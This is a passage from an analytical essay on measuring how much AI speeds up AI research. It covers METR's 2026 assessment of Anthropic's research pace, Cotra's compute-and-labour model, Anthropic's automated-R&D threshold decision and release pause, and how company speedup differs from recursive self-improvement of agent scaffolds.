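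TasteVal also gives the Researcher a problem with quick, checkable feedback, so it doesn't test the choice of problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with papers that human researchers later published in the same fields. The models' research taste fell well short of that of human researchers. When a proposal resembled a human paper, the similarity was usually in the problem and motivation, and much less often in the method or plan. However, the published papers are the standard, so a good idea that no human published would count against the model.

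### The speed of a company's research

Higher scores on research tasks don't necessarily make a company faster, because people may have to check the results and experiments still take time. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Human code review then became a bottleneck. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

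Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 survey of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR staff later worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to investigate the company's overall pace. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate applies only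 to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The timing of the speedup also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate, while the internal models' scores suggest a faster trend.

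*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in progress, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the 2, or 40% of current progress.

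Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors.

A doubled pace would mean that AI helps researchers a great deal. In Anthropic's example, progress has to rise from 9-fold to 81-fold a year. If compute still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of 3-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this a step further. Better algorithms come from researchers and from compute for experiments, and in a simple model where both matter equally,

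speed of discovery = √(research labour × experimental compute)

Researchers with the same experimental compute would have to get nine times as much done to make discoveries three times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to its assessment, puts the range at about 4 to 9 times and raises the estimate to around 10 because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. This is a rough model with very uncertain inputs, but it explains how a company's staff could work many times faster while its models improve only twice as fast.

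In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the unpublished version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own threshold.

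On 9 November, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than observations of current models, in an explanation quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

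Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety measures could keep up. The policy's list of measures for this threshold doesn't include a pause. Anthropic also plans a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

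### From faster research to a gain factor

A model can be good at research without making its company much faster. Faster work at a company also doesn't mean that any one system is improving itself. Measuring a model's research ability and measuring its company's speed lead to different conclusions about scaffold editing.

| Quantity | Evidence | Relevance to scaffold editing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at research tasks | RSI Index, TasteVal, Anthropic's tests | An improver that chooses better experiments should waste fewer trials |
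| Speed of a company's research | METR's assessment, Anthropic's figures for code | Weak, because staff, compute and newly trained models all contribute |
| Gain factor of a system that improves itself | None of these measurements | Direct, because it shows whether the loop's gains grow or shrink |

If TasteVal's result carried over to scaffolds, an improver with a multiplier of 2.3 would need less than half the experimental compute to find an equally good scaffold, but its skill would come from its weights. Most of the models in TasteVal used the same kind of simple scaffold, and the improvement from one model to the next came mainly from the model itself, which a company had trained.

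METR's result is limited in a different way because it compares only two periods, which can't distinguish a one-time lasting speedup from compounding gains. If a company's yearly progress goes from 1 to 2 and stays at 2, AI has made the company permanently faster, but progress has stopped accelerating. If it goes from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8, the gains are compounding. Cotra argues that even staying at 2 would require AI to help more each year, since new discoveries keep getting harder, and that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

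The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) makes these quantities easy to confuse. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the term's sudden popularity to Anthropic's report on code output, which is a measure of productivity. When OpenAI published two pieces about RSI in September 2026, Willison joked that the term was "their new AGI" and noted that one piece never spelled out the abbreviation. His criticism seems fair when a company labels a set of ordinary research tasks RSI, but it applies less to Anthropic's essay. Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and writes, "We are not there yet". It also reports that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals, and considers the possibility that progress will stall.

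Anthropic's definition differs from Sunehag's, which is the one that matters for scaffolds. A system could build its successors without human help while each one improved on the last by less and less. An agent with frozen weights could become a better scaffold editor in every round without ever building a successor model. That agent would be improving recursively by Sunehag's definition but not by Anthropic's.
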